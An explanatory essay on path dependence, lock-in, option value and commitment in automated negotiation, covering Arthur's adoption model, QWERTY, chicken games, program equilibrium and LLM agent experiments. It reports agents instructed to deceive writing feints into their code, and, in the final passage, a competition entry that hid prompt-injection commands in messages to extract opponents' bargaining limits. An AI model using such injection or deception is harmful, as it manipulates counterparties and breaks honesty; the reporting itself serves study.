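# Path dependence and reversibility in automated negotiation and decision-making

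## What path dependence, lock-in and reversibility mean

Automated negotiation is bargaining that software carries out for a person or an organisation. Automated decision-making extends this delegation to buying, judging claims and advising on the use of force. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions to reach a goal someone has set. Suppose a food company lets an AI agent buy its cardboard packaging. The company is the agent's principal, the party it acts for. At two in the morning the agent accepts a supplier's offer of a year's boxes at a fixed price and sends back a signed contract. At nine the purchasing manager reads the contract and dislikes the price. How much she can still change depends on what has happened since the agent signed.

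If the supplier has done nothing yet and agrees to drop the deal, the result is restoration, meaning that the affected state returns to what it was before the decision. If the supplier has already bought the board and holds her to the contract, she may be able to pay a fee to get out. That is compensation, a further act that makes up for the decision without restoring the earlier state. The company is out of the contract but has lost the fee. She can instead let the contract run and tell the agent to get her approval before signing anything longer than a month. This is prospective change, which alters the rule for the future but leaves its past effects in place.

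The everyday word "reversible" doesn't distinguish between these. The company's software can delete the order from its own records in a second, but the deletion restores nothing at the supplier's factory. Even if the supplier agrees to cancel, it has learned what price the company would accept, and a rival that had capacity on Monday may have sold it by Tuesday. The economic historian Paul David remarks in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (2000) that events happen and never "un-happen". In practice people restore particular things, such as a bank balance or a legal position, so it helps to specify which.

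One regretted contract is not yet path dependence. For that, the outcome has to depend on the order of earlier events, including small or accidental ones. Suppose a rival's offer arrived ten minutes after the agent had signed, and the agent would have taken it had it come first. Over the year the company sets its packing machines to the winner's box sizes, connects its stock system to the winner's and stops asking anyone else for quotes. Next year's contract goes to the same firm, largely because of ten minutes on one night. The company has drifted into lock-in, a state that has become very costly or unlikely to leave, so that few of the earlier possible outcomes remain likely. Its switching cost is what a move to another supplier would take in money, time, data and skill. (Some writers on AI and political institutions keep "lock-in" for arrangements that would hold more or less indefinitely;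 a packaging contract needs nothing so grand.)

History can also matter without locking anyone in. A company that has suffered under one long contract may change course and sign only short ones for the next decade. The political scientist Paul Pierson sets such cases aside in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) and studies processes in which each step makes the next step in the same direction more likely. He illustrates this with an urn holding one black ball and one red. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats until the urn is full. The first draw raises the share of the drawn colour from a half to two thirds. Once the urn holds a thousand balls, a draw shifts the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The mix therefore settles at a level that depends mostly on the early draws and can't be predicted before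 they happen.

### Arthur's model of adoption

The standard account of how accidents harden into lock-in comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur. He worked it out in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and published it as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two technologies, A and B, compete for a long line of adopters. Each adopter must choose when their turn comes and keeps the choice afterwards. The payoff is a private preference plus a bonus for popularity:

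payoff from A = a + r × (number of earlier adopters of A)

payoff from B = b + r × (number of earlier adopters of B)

The number r is how much each earlier adopter adds to an option's value, for instance because its makers learn from use and sell the next customer a better version.

With r = 0.5, an adopter who values A at 10 and B at 8 chooses B once it leads by more than 4 adopters, because 0.5 times the lead then exceeds their 2-point preference for A. Half the people in the line have these tastes. The other half value B at 10 and A at 8, and choose A once it leads by more than 4.

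When adopters arrive in random order, each follows their own taste as long as neither option leads by more than 4, so A's lead is equally likely to go up or down by one with each adoption. One option is certain to lead by 5 eventually, which takes 25 adoptions on average with these numbers. If that option is A, its popularity is worth 2.5 extra points to the next B-lover, enough to outweigh a preference of 2, so the B-lover chooses A. Everyone after that also chooses A, because each choice widens the lead. An observer who knows everyone's tastes can predict that one technology will take the rest of the market, but has only even odds of naming it.

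A stronger preference on one side makes its option more likely to win but doesn't guarantee it. If the A-lovers valued A at 12 instead of 10, they would hold out until B led by 9, and A would win 9 times in 14. A smaller r makes the contest last longer. In *Path Dependence*, the economic historian Douglas Puffert reprints Arthur's payoffs with a gain of one point for every ten adopters, so r is 0.1 and the critical lead is 20. It then takes about 440 adoptions on average for one option to win, compared with 25 in the original example.

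When r is zero, the random order in which adopters arrive averages out and the market splits evenly. When r is negative, as when an option's popularity raises the price of a scarce input, newcomers favor the option that has fallen behind, so the market again splits evenly. The order of arrival has a lasting effect only when r is positive.

Intervening is easier while A's lead is small. When A leads by 5, a B-lover prefers A by only half a point, so a one-point subsidy on B is enough to make that person choose B. When A leads by 25, the margin is 10.5 points, and the same subsidy doesn't change the choice. A subsidy large enough to work then may tip the whole market to B, which is why Arthur compares a policy of keeping two such technologies in balance to standing on a razor's edge.

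Every adopter in this story acts sensibly, but the result depends on some strong assumptions: nobody can wait, nobody's payoff depends on later adopters, and nobody owns A or B or sets its price. The popularity bonus also has to keep growing. Arthur notes that if the gains from experience run out, both technologies can coexist.

### When a lock-in counts as a harm

In the worked example no outcome is best for everybody. If A wins, the B-lovers are a little disappointed, and they would have had company on the other side had B won. To show that a market can settle on the worse option, Arthur used a different set of payoffs, the same for every adopter:

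| Earlier adopters of the same option | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 31 |

The first adopter chooses A because it gives 10 points and B gives only 4. The second adopter has even more reason to choose A, and no one ever adopts B. A hundred adopters get a total of 1,450 points from A, but would have got 1,750 if they had all chosen B.

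The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) that real markets contain people with a reason to prevent this. Suppose somebody owns B and can see the table. The owner could give discounts of a little over 6 points to each of the first ten customers and 3 to each of the next ten, about 90 points in all. B would then be worth as much as an A that nobody has adopted. After that B would sell without discounts, and the owner could recover the 90 points from later customers. For the bad outcome to last, someone must know that B is better and yet fail to profit from knowing it. Liebowitz and Margolis thought this combination rare.

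Liebowitz and Margolis also divided path dependence into three degrees, which the packaging contract can illustrate. If the two suppliers were equally good and the accident of timing picked one, the path dependence is first-degree. The outcome depends on history, but nobody has lost by it. Suppose instead that the losing supplier invents a cheaper board six months later. The company now regrets its contract, but no one could have known, so Liebowitz and Margolis call this second-degree and decline to call it inefficient. In a third-degree case, the better quote was already in the agent's inbox when it signed, so the agent passed up a better choice that was feasible at the time. Even then, they would see no error if comparing the quotes would have cost more than it saved. They argued that only third-degree cases amount to a failure of markets, and they knew of no convincing example.

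The most famous candidate was the typewriter keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), David traced the QWERTY layout to the 1870s, when the inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys to stop the typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters, and rival designs that did not jam were coming onto the market. Then touch typing arrived, and teachers taught it on QWERTY. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, which gave more typists a reason to learn the layout. Retraining typists was expensive and changing a keyboard was not, so manufacturers of other layouts switched to QWERTY. It had become the standard by the mid-1890s, just as the mechanical reason for it was disappearing. David added that US Navy experiments in the 1940s had shown that switching to the rival Dvorak layout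 repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

That last claim did not hold up. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior and showed that the experiments behind the dramatic figures were dubious. The ergonomic studies they cited put Dvorak's advantage at two to six per cent, though Puffert reports an estimate of about ten per cent from the ergonomics specialist Donald Norman. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further than either side and treats QWERTY and its foreign relatives, such as the French AZERTY, as highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs. Puffert seems right that the case against switching stands, but that the critics never addressed David's explanation of how QWERTY won, which depended on who taught typing. The keyboard is therefore decent evidence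 that historical events determined the standard, but poor evidence that the outcome was much worse than the alternative.

In his 2000 reply, David wrote that path dependence is a property of a process, and that whether the result is wasteful is a separate question. By lock-in, he and Arthur meant only that a system has entered a region it cannot leave without an outside shock, and that region may be a good one. He also thought the critics had defined their serious case in a way that made examples scarce. They required that everyone would gain by moving even after paying all the costs of the move, but sensible people would already have moved in that case. David added that a high cost of escape may itself be part of the damage. His example was the old computer code that threatened to fail when the year 2000 arrived. Money spent on such repairs can look like productive investment when some of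 it is a delayed cost of a hasty decision.

On this last point the two sides are closer than they sound, since the critics' definition covers a feasible improvement that people passed up in the past. They mostly disagree about how often this happens. The small coal wagon that British railways kept until the middle of the twentieth century is a stronger candidate than the keyboard. Puffert cites research by the historian Scott, who estimated that larger wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 per cent. But collieries and others owned many of the wagons, regulation obliged the railways either to haul them or to compensate the owners, and the savings would come only once most of the old stock had gone. The small wagons disappeared after the state nationalised coal and the railways. Even so, nobody has shown that the gain would have covered the cost of changing the property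 rights sooner.

So anyone who calls a lock-in harmful must show that a better alternative existed and that someone could have reached it at acceptable cost, now or at an identifiable moment in the past. The fact that a lock-in persists doesn't prove either. For the packaging contract, the evidence would be a lower quote for the same boxes and a rough estimate of what it would have cost to wait for that quote or to negotiate a right to cancel.

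The three degrees leave out who gains and who loses, which matters in bargaining. If the agent merely overpaid, the boxes still arrive and the supplier gets the extra money, so the principal has lost but the economy as a whole may not have. Harm to the principal and wasted resources therefore have to be proved separately. Puffert makes the same criticism about contests between firms, where who wins matters a great deal to the firms even if customers do equally well either way.

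### Why political institutions are harder to change

The critics' case depends on features of markets, namely ownership, prices, and a profit for whoever organises the escape from lock-in. Pierson argues that politics is especially prone to self-reinforcing processes, for four reasons. First, political action is mostly collective, so a voter who backs a new party gains little unless many others do the same. Second, formal institutions play a central part and resist change, and a citizen who dislikes a tax law cannot switch to another. Third, those who hold authority can use it to increase their advantage, for example by rewriting the rules of the next election. Fourth, political results are hard to judge. A firm can see from its accounts that it chose badly, but a ministry can run a failing programme for years without agreeing that it is failing.

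People sometimes make an arrangement hard to reverse on purpose. Liebowitz and Margolis mention, in a footnote, the economist Oliver Williamson's suggestion that parties to a political bargain may make it hard to change so that nobody can back out.

Pierson argues from the general character of politics and does not measure how much harder reform is there than in a market. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) repeated that claims of inferior lock-in lack empirical support, but they confined that verdict to private markets and said that less is known elsewhere, so it does not rule out his argument. The distinction between markets and politics matters when governments delegate decisions to software. A company unhappy with its purchasing software can look for another vendor. If an agency's software rejects a person's benefit claim, that person has no other agency to apply to and depends on whatever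 appeal the law provides.

### The range of systems

Automated negotiation and decision-making software varies widely. The simplest kind follows a fixed rule in code, such as ordering 10,000 boxes from the first supplier on the list when stock falls below 2,000. Bidding and trading programs exchange numerical offers under a set protocol, often using a formula for how fast to concede. Scoring systems that learn from past cases rank insurance claims for a clerk or possible targets for an officer, who may or may not look further. AI agents built on language models read a supplier's email, argue about delivery dates in ordinary sentences and pay the invoice.

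These systems fix a course of events in different ways. Anyone who can read the reorder rule knows in advance what it will do, and can trace its choice of supplier to whoever typed the list and put one at the top. An agent that bargains in prose may promise something that no one at the company drafted or expected. The reorder rule is also closer to Arthur's adopter than most purchasing managers are, because it acts when its turn comes, cannot wait, and takes no account of next year unless a programmer has provided for that. The escape that Liebowitz and Margolis describe requires someone with foresight. A language-model agent could in principle supply some of it, by holding out for a second quote or asking for a clause that lets the company leave after three months. Experiments are needed to show how often such agents do so.

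## When to keep a choice open and when to be bound by it

An agent that holds out for a second quote, or pays extra for a clause that lets the company leave after three months, is spending its principal's money on flexibility. Economists worked out how to price flexibility in the 1970s, mostly for decisions about wild land. Bargaining researchers had already noticed that a negotiator can do better by giving flexibility up. Both ideas are right in different situations, and which one applies depends largely on whether someone on the other side behaves differently because a choice is still open.

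### What waiting is worth

Option value is the extra worth of keeping a choice open while there is more to learn. The idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974). In the simplest version, a planner must decide whether to develop a tract of land now or wait. Development is permanent, and nobody yet knows what the land is worth undeveloped. A planner who compares average benefits as if she had to settle the matter today overlooks the fact that if she waits, she will know more next year and can still build then.

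Twenty years later, in their book *Investment Under Uncertainty*, the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to firms. A firm that could sink money into a factory holds something like a financial option, which it uses up by investing. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its manual on cost-benefit analysis, quotes their conclusion that the lost option should be counted as a cost of the investment.

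Suppose the packaging company is considering handing all its purchasing to an automated system. There is a 60% chance that the system would gain the company $100,000 and a 40% chance that it would lose the company $80,000. Waiting six months would cost $10,000, and by then other firms' experience will have shown which is the case.

| Choice today | If the system is good (0.6) | If the system is bad (0.4) | Average |
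|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt, with no way back | 100 | −80 | 28 |
| Wait, then decide | 90 | −10 | 50 |
| Adopt, and pay c to drop it if it proves bad | 100 | −c | 60 − 0.4c |

An ordinary cost-benefit test would approve irreversible adoption, because 28 is more than zero. Waiting is still better by 22. The company gives up 10 for certain and in return avoids a loss of 80 in four cases out of ten, which is worth 32 on average. The size of the possible gain plays no part in this comparison. If a good system were worth 1,000, waiting would still lead by 22, provided the delay still cost only 10. (It probably would cost more, since every month without a very good system is a month of lost savings.)

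If the company can drop the system as soon as it proves bad, at a cost of c, adopting now is worth 60 − 0.4c, which beats waiting when c is below 25. A company that can leave for 5 should adopt now and expect 58, while one that would have to pay 60 should wait, because adopting now is worth only 36. Once c passes 80, leaving costs more than staying, so the company would keep a bad system and adopting now is again worth 28. When leaving costs nothing, the company has no reason to wait for news. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* reaches the same conclusion about investment in general: if a firm can reverse an investment, uncertainty has no effect on its timing. Anyone who wants firms to adopt new systems quickly therefore has a reason to want the cost of leaving to be low.

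The example also distinguishes two quantities that economists have often treated as one. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the environmental and financial versions of option value are formally equivalent. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, showed how they differ. The environmental version is the value of learning to someone who has already decided to wait. Here it is 32, because waiting is worth 50 with the news and would be worth 18 without it. The financial version is the net value of being allowed to postpone. Here it is 22, which is 50 minus the 28 the company would get if it had to decide now or never. Using 32 as the benefit of delay overstates it, because that figure leaves out the cost of delay.

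Waiting is worthwhile only if the company learns something from it. If the company expected to know no more in six months than it does today, it should adopt now, since adopting now is worth 28 and waiting is worth 18. Suppose instead that it runs a pilot during the six months, and that the pilot is equally accurate whichever kind of system it is testing. Waiting then beats irreversible adoption only if the pilot is right more than about 76 per cent of the time. A pilot restricted to easy orders from familiar suppliers may well be less accurate than that.

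The bottom row of the table is also optimistic, because it assumes that a bad system does no damage before the company drops it. If the system loses 15 before anyone notices, adopting now makes sense only if the exit cost is no more than 10. Exit costs also tend to grow. If c starts at 5 and rises by 4 a month as staff adapt to the system, adopting now beats waiting only if the company can detect a bad system within five months. The organisation making the decision may also not bear most of the loss. When an agency's software wrongly rejects benefit claims, most of the loss falls on the claimants, so an agency that counts only its own costs will adopt too early.

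Waiting can also remove options. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions is hard to recover, but warming is also hard to reverse. A company that waits six months may find that the vendor has assigned its engineers to a competitor. The case for waiting on all-or-nothing decisions also does not automatically apply to decisions about how much to adopt, such as whether to automate a tenth of purchasing or half of it.

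Estimates of how much it matters to keep a choice open vary enormously. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1986) ran simulations and found that, with reasonable assumptions, a firm should wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, in which option value mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuations right. In a survey about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa, the compensation people implicitly wanted for giving up the chance to learn more was over 75 per cent of the average amount they would pay for the improvement, though only 158 people took part. None of these cases is close to buying software, so a realistic figure for c would be more useful to the packaging company than any of them.

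### Giving up the power to retreat

In the worked example, the chance of a bad system stays at 0.4 whatever the company does. The other party to a deal, however, can respond to the company's choices. Suppose the vendor has to spend 30 adapting the system to this one customer and loses that money if the customer leaves. If the company insists on a free right to leave, the vendor can raise the price by 12, its average loss. The company then pays for the right through the higher price, and adopting now is worth 48. If the vendor charges a leaving fee of 30 instead, adopting now is also worth 48. In both cases, it is better to wait.

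Flexibility can be a disadvantage in bargaining, and a bargainer can gain by making himself unable to compromise. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 and a seller who knows it. The buyer would like to pay $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him when he says he will go no higher. So the buyer makes a legally enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At any higher price, the house would now cost him over $21,000 in all, more than it is worth to him. He shows the seller the bet, and she can take $16,000 or keep the house.

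A buyer's bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000 fails as a commitment if the seller can negotiate with the third party. She can offer him a small sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell at $16,000 if he refuses, which would leave him with nothing. The buyer would do better to send an agent whose instructions nobody can change in time, such as Schelling's purchaser, whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. An agent can also help because its own incentives differ from the buyer's. For example, an insurance company's threat to sue is more convincing than a motorist's because the company has a reputation to maintain in later accidents. All of these commitments depend on the other party seeing and understanding the restriction, and without that they reduce flexibility for no benefit.

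In the game of chicken, a player can lose a lot by keeping even a little flexibility. Companies A and B are negotiating a joint contract, and each wants the same clause written in its own favour. Each can yield or hold firm. The table gives A's payoff and then B's.

| | B yields | B holds |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A holds | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose A sends an agent that will always hold, and B knows it. B gets 1 by yielding and 0 by holding, so B yields and A gets 4. Now suppose A's managers are watching and, if B also holds, will recall the agent and yield with probability q. B gets 4 if they do. Holding is then worth 4q to B on average and yielding is still worth 1, so B yields only when q is below 1/4.

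A's payoff drops sharply once q passes that threshold. With q at 0.2, B yields and A gets 4. With q at 0.3, B holds, the deal collapses seven times in ten, and A gets 0.3 on average. A would do better with no commitment at all, since managers who were certain to step in would give it 1 every time. B acts on its estimate of q, so A can also do badly with a perfectly rigid agent. If B wrongly thinks there is an even chance of a recall, B holds and both companies get nothing.

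If both parties can commit themselves, they may end up with no deal. Schelling imagines a culture in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding. Whoever says them first wins, because the other person can only take the offer or leave it. He then supposes that the two bargain by letter and that each oath binds when it is signed. Both may sign incompatible oaths before either letter arrives, and then there is no sale, although many prices would have suited them both. A party who cannot receive messages has an advantage, because news of the other's commitment cannot deter him from making his own.

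In the chicken game, two agents that have both committed to hold get 0 each. If the companies must choose their agents' instructions without seeing each other's choice, neither can count on the other to give way. In the balanced outcome, each company commits its agent to holding half the time, because holding and yielding then have the same average payoff, 2. Both agents hold in a quarter of encounters. Each company would get 3 if both could be relied on to compromise.

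An unreliable recall procedure makes this worse. If both agents hold, let r be the probability that the managers on both sides notice in time and settle on the compromise worth 3 each. This makes holding less dangerous, so companies do it more often. If r is 0.2, each holds about 71 per cent of the time, and talks collapse in about 41 per cent of encounters, compared with 25 per cent when no one could step in. Once r reaches a third, everybody holds. The procedure has to work more than three times in four before collapses become rarer than they were without it. These figures depend on the payoffs used here, but the mechanism is general, because people take more risks when they have some protection, even if it sometimes fails.

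Commitment also protects people against threats, because there is no point in threatening someone who has no power to give in. Schelling mentions lorries with a sign saying that the driver does not control the alarm and locks, and police officers who, before speaking to a driver, write the car's number on a numbered ticket that cannot be erased. A purchasing agent that cannot exceed a set price, whatever a supplier claims or threatens, benefits in the same way.

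### Software as a commitment device

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that one cannot back out or would lose by doing so, and calls it credible when others believe that the actor will follow through. AI agents seem well suited to making such commitments. A principal can build an agent that erases what the other side has told it, whereas a person cannot forget a trade secret on request. An agent can also apply conditions too complicated for a contract that people have to draft and check by hand.

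One simple tool is escrow, in which a third party holds money and releases it when a stated condition is met. Another is a smart contract, a program on a ledger shared by many computers that carries out its terms automatically. Suppose A pays a deposit worth 2 points into such a program, which will give the money away if A yields. If B holds, A now gets −1 by yielding and 0 by holding, so A does better to let its agent hold. This is Schelling's bet without the third party. If the program has no release function, B cannot bribe anyone to release the deposit, though a court may still order someone to repay what the program has paid out.

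The same tools support promises as well as threats. Suppose a supplier will not ship 10,000 boxes before the company pays, and the company will not pay before the boxes arrive. If the company puts the payment in escrow, to be released on proof of delivery, each side's commitment depends on what the other does, so neither has to trust the other. Both gain from a trade that might not otherwise have happened.

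Conditional commitments can achieve the most when programs can read each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In one common version, both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, so two sensible players end up with 1 each. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) lets the players submit programs instead of moves. If both submit the same short program, which cooperates when the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise, both get 3. A player who submits anything else makes the other program defect and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. This makes cooperation possible in a single encounter, without the threat of punishment in later rounds.

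Tennenholtz proved more generally that any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium between programs if it gives each player at least a certain minimum. That minimum is the lowest payoff the other players can hold someone to when that person responds as well as possible. In the game of chicken it is 1, so the compromise of 3 each qualifies, but so does the outcome in which A gets 4 and B gets 1. Programs that read one another can therefore make an agreement binding, whether it is fair or extorted by A, but this ability doesn't determine which agreement they reach.

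Tennenholtz's program is fragile because it requires identical text, so one extra space in the other program makes it defect. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) replaced the comparison of texts with proof. Their programs can cooperate with programs written differently and never cooperate with one that defects. One later design defects unless it finds a proof, within a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Two copies of this program cooperate if the length limit is generous enough, even though each one's choice seems to depend on the other's. The logician Martin Löb proved that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", then it can prove the statement. The program's code supplies such a conditional, so each copy can find a proof that the other will cooperate.

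Simulation is a simpler route. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise does whatever the other program would do against it. If that probability is 5 per cent, two such programs simulate each other to a depth of about 20 on average before one cooperates without simulating and the chain ends. With three players, each simulation can start two more, so the number of simulations can keep growing, a problem that *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) compares to a hydra.

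People who write such programs cannot always predict how the programs will behave. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) presents pairs of designs that look certain to defect against each other but cooperate, and others that do the reverse, even though each side can see all of the other's rules. Real agents see much less. One may know only that the other comes from the same company, or may be able to question it without seeing inside it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to such partial views. In its experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency raised both the amount of cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the amount that emerged when more successful programs displaced less successful ones.

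Language models make all this less abstract because they can read and write programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time when revealing names were removed from the programs, and 84 per cent when every name in the code was scrambled. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. Models have improved a good deal since then, so current ones would probably do at least as well.

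If a player is 88 per cent sure that the other program will return cooperation and punish defection, whether to cooperate depends on the stakes. With the payoffs above, cooperating makes sense for anyone who is more than a third sure. But if being cheated meant losing 20 instead of earning nothing, the player would need to be over 91 per cent sure.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents built on Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other over ten rounds. Each agent saw its opponent's program from the previous round. They told some agents to deceive where it helped. Only those agents wrote feints into their code, but they did not score much better than their opponents. This result is encouraging, though it comes from small games and a single model.

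Hammond and colleagues found that mutual code-reading had no practical use yet. They also warn that the power to commit, which helps strangers trade, serves bad purposes as easily as good ones. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, works better if the attacker can guarantee to restore the files after payment. An agent that has committed itself can also push risks or costs onto others and behave irresponsibly. Even a generous commitment can backfire if others are free to adapt to it. They cite the American restaurant chain Red Lobster, whose offer of endless shrimp some have blamed for its bankruptcy.

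Brinkmanship follows from how the recall probability affects credibility. If a threat is credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, anyone who wants to make threats has a reason to remove the human, and the threat is then carried out even when it rests on a mistake. Automated nuclear retaliation is the extreme case. Each side also has a reason to hurry, because whoever commits first does best. Hammond and colleagues call this a commitment race. People who are rushing to commit have little time to check whether the commitment is a good one, even though option value is a reason to delay until they have checked.

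### Would stubborn agents fight wars of attrition?

In *Two Models for Agentic AI* (2025), an op-ed for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu contrasts AI that advises people with AI that acts for them. He argues that few people dare to refuse every compromise, and those who do get a bad reputation. A developer can train an autonomous agent to always refuse, and no one can coax it into compromising. Firms with such agents would at first gain at the expense of everyone else. If everybody had them, the agents would push every dispute to the brink of breakdown, in what game theorists call a war of attrition. An AI adviser might also recommend refusing every compromise, but a person would decide whether to follow the advice.

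The game of chicken supports the part about unequal access. If only A has an agent that cannot yield, A gets 4 and B gets 1, whereas a compromise would give them 3 each. A gains only half of what B loses, and the rest is wasted. The game also supports his claim that giving everyone the same agent would not help, since two agents that never yield get nothing.

Acemoglu's prediction that every conflict would go to the brink is harder to defend. As more agents hold firm, each gains less by doing so, and once more than half hold firm, an agent that yields earns more on average than one that doesn't. Owners who watch their results would therefore stop buying stubborn agents at about that point. A quarter of encounters would still end in collapse, which is serious damage. But when opponents don't swerve either, training an agent to win is not the same as training it never to swerve. Acemoglu's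 picture fits best where high stakes and rare encounters prevent owners from learning from results. As Hammond and colleagues describe, this could arise when a developer trains a negotiating agent against too narrow a range of opponents, producing one that is catastrophically overconfident when it meets a different kind.

The seller's alternatives also matter, and Acemoglu's example assumes that the seller has no other buyer. If B could get 2 from somebody else, B would walk away from an agent that offers only 1, and A would gain nothing by being tough. So an uncompromising purchasing agent is a danger mainly to suppliers who depend on one customer.

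The term "war of attrition" describes a dispute between sides that might give in. In the standard model, two parties dispute a prize worth 100, and each day of deadlock costs each of them 2. In the symmetric equilibrium, each has about a 2 per cent chance of giving in on any day, which is just enough to justify the other's cost of waiting another day. The dispute lasts about 25 days on average, and the parties together spend about 100, the full value of the prize. Software that cut the daily cost to 0.2 would not reduce this total, because the parties would hold out about ten times as long. Two agents that can never concede are simply deadlocked. If one side visibly cannot concede while the other can, the dispute should end on the first day. The long, expensive fights that Acemoglu fears therefore require agents that are stubborn but not known to be unable to concede.

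Putting a person in charge does not remove the problem either. Schelling's examples all involve people: union officials who stir up their members so that the officials cannot accept less, and governments that cultivate a public opinion that forbids concessions. Acemoglu seems right that autonomous agents would make this tactic easier and available to more people, but he offers no measurements of how such agents bargain, so the size of the effect is unknown.

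### An agent the owner can replace

All of these arguments depend on the same agent still negotiating, with the same instructions, when the deadlock comes. B's software receives only messages, not information about who wrote the instructions behind them or whether A's owner has just replaced those instructions. Hammond and colleagues warn that people who deploy agents may claim to be running one kind of agent while using another.

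In the game of chicken, this nearly destroys the commitment. Once B holds, A's owner gets 0 if the agent stands firm and 1 if it gives way. An owner who can quietly swap the agent will do so, however firm the agent is. That makes q equal to 1, and B can work this out in advance. Any owner can announce that "our agent never yields", whether or not it is true, so no opponent should believe it.

Program equilibrium depends on the same assumption. In Tennenholtz's setting, the players give their programs to a computer, which runs exactly what they submitted. Because the code can't change after submission, each program can rely on what it has read. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, the agents could rewrite their code before every new round, so a program bound its author for only one round. If two companies only email each other their agents' code, either can still run something different.

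An owner can still make the commitment believable in several ways, the oldest of which is to be out of reach. Schelling's messenger is convincing because his principal is too far away to send new orders before time runs out. An agent that closes a deal in two seconds while its owner sleeps has the same advantage, but only in that negotiation. Reputation can also make a commitment believable where the same parties meet often and can identify each other. Hammond and colleagues suggest giving each agent a unique identifier so that a record can build up, but an owner who can discard an identity and start another has little to lose by breaking a commitment.

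A cryptographic "proof of inference" can also help, by showing that a particular model produced a particular answer, ideally without revealing the model's contents. This would expose an owner who advertises one agent and runs another. But the proof covers only answers already given, so it does not commit the owner to anything in the future. To make that commitment, the owner has to give something up in advance, such as control of the agent to a third party that both sides trust, or a deposit that is lost if the agent gives way. In the game of chicken, the deposit must be worth more than the 1 point the owner would gain by recalling the agent.

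The deposit is also an exit cost, like the c in the purchasing example. If an owner makes it large enough to convince the other side, her own mistakes become expensive to correct, so she has to check the agent's instructions before the agent starts.

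## How first offers and early steps steer automated negotiators

Suppose the manager has checked her packaging agent's instructions, which are to buy 10,000 boxes a month for a year, aim for $1.00 a box and never pay more than $1.20. She lets it start. The agent searches a trade directory, finds ten suppliers and writes to three of them. Supplier A replies within seconds and asks for $1.18. The agent offers $1.05, A comes down to $1.14, and the agent accepts. Twenty minutes later, supplier B quotes $1.02.

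Each step left fewer choices for the next. The instructions gave the agent two numbers to bargain between. Searching the directory excluded every firm not listed there, and the agent then ignored seven of the ten firms it found. The price of $1.14 looked good because it was four cents below A's opening price. The agent accepted it before comparing A with B, which cost the company $14,400 over the year. A manager who had to approve the contract might have missed this, because the file would show only one supplier and a discount.

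None of the agent's steps was absurd, since waiting has drawbacks and A might have withdrawn its offer. Researchers have tested most of these steps separately, usually in simpler settings than purchasing, and the results suggest that some go wrong far more often than others.

### The principal's instructions

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents bargained with each other in about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a tenancy and a job. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so lasting differences between them came from their instructions.

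Agents with warm, friendly instructions reached agreement more often but claimed less value per deal than agents with dominant instructions. The entrants wrote their own prompts, so other qualities of the warm prompts may explain part of this difference. The best all-round entry had its agent prepare before bargaining by working out its role, valuing each item, setting a price range and a walk-away point, assessing the other side and choosing a strategy. It reached a deal in 81 per cent of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed.

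The entry that claimed the most value worked differently. It hid commands in its messages that made opposing agents reveal their bargaining positions, a technique called prompt injection. Once an agent has disclosed its limit, it has little left to bargain with, however well it argues afterwards. (The opposing agents rated these encounters among the worst in the competition.)

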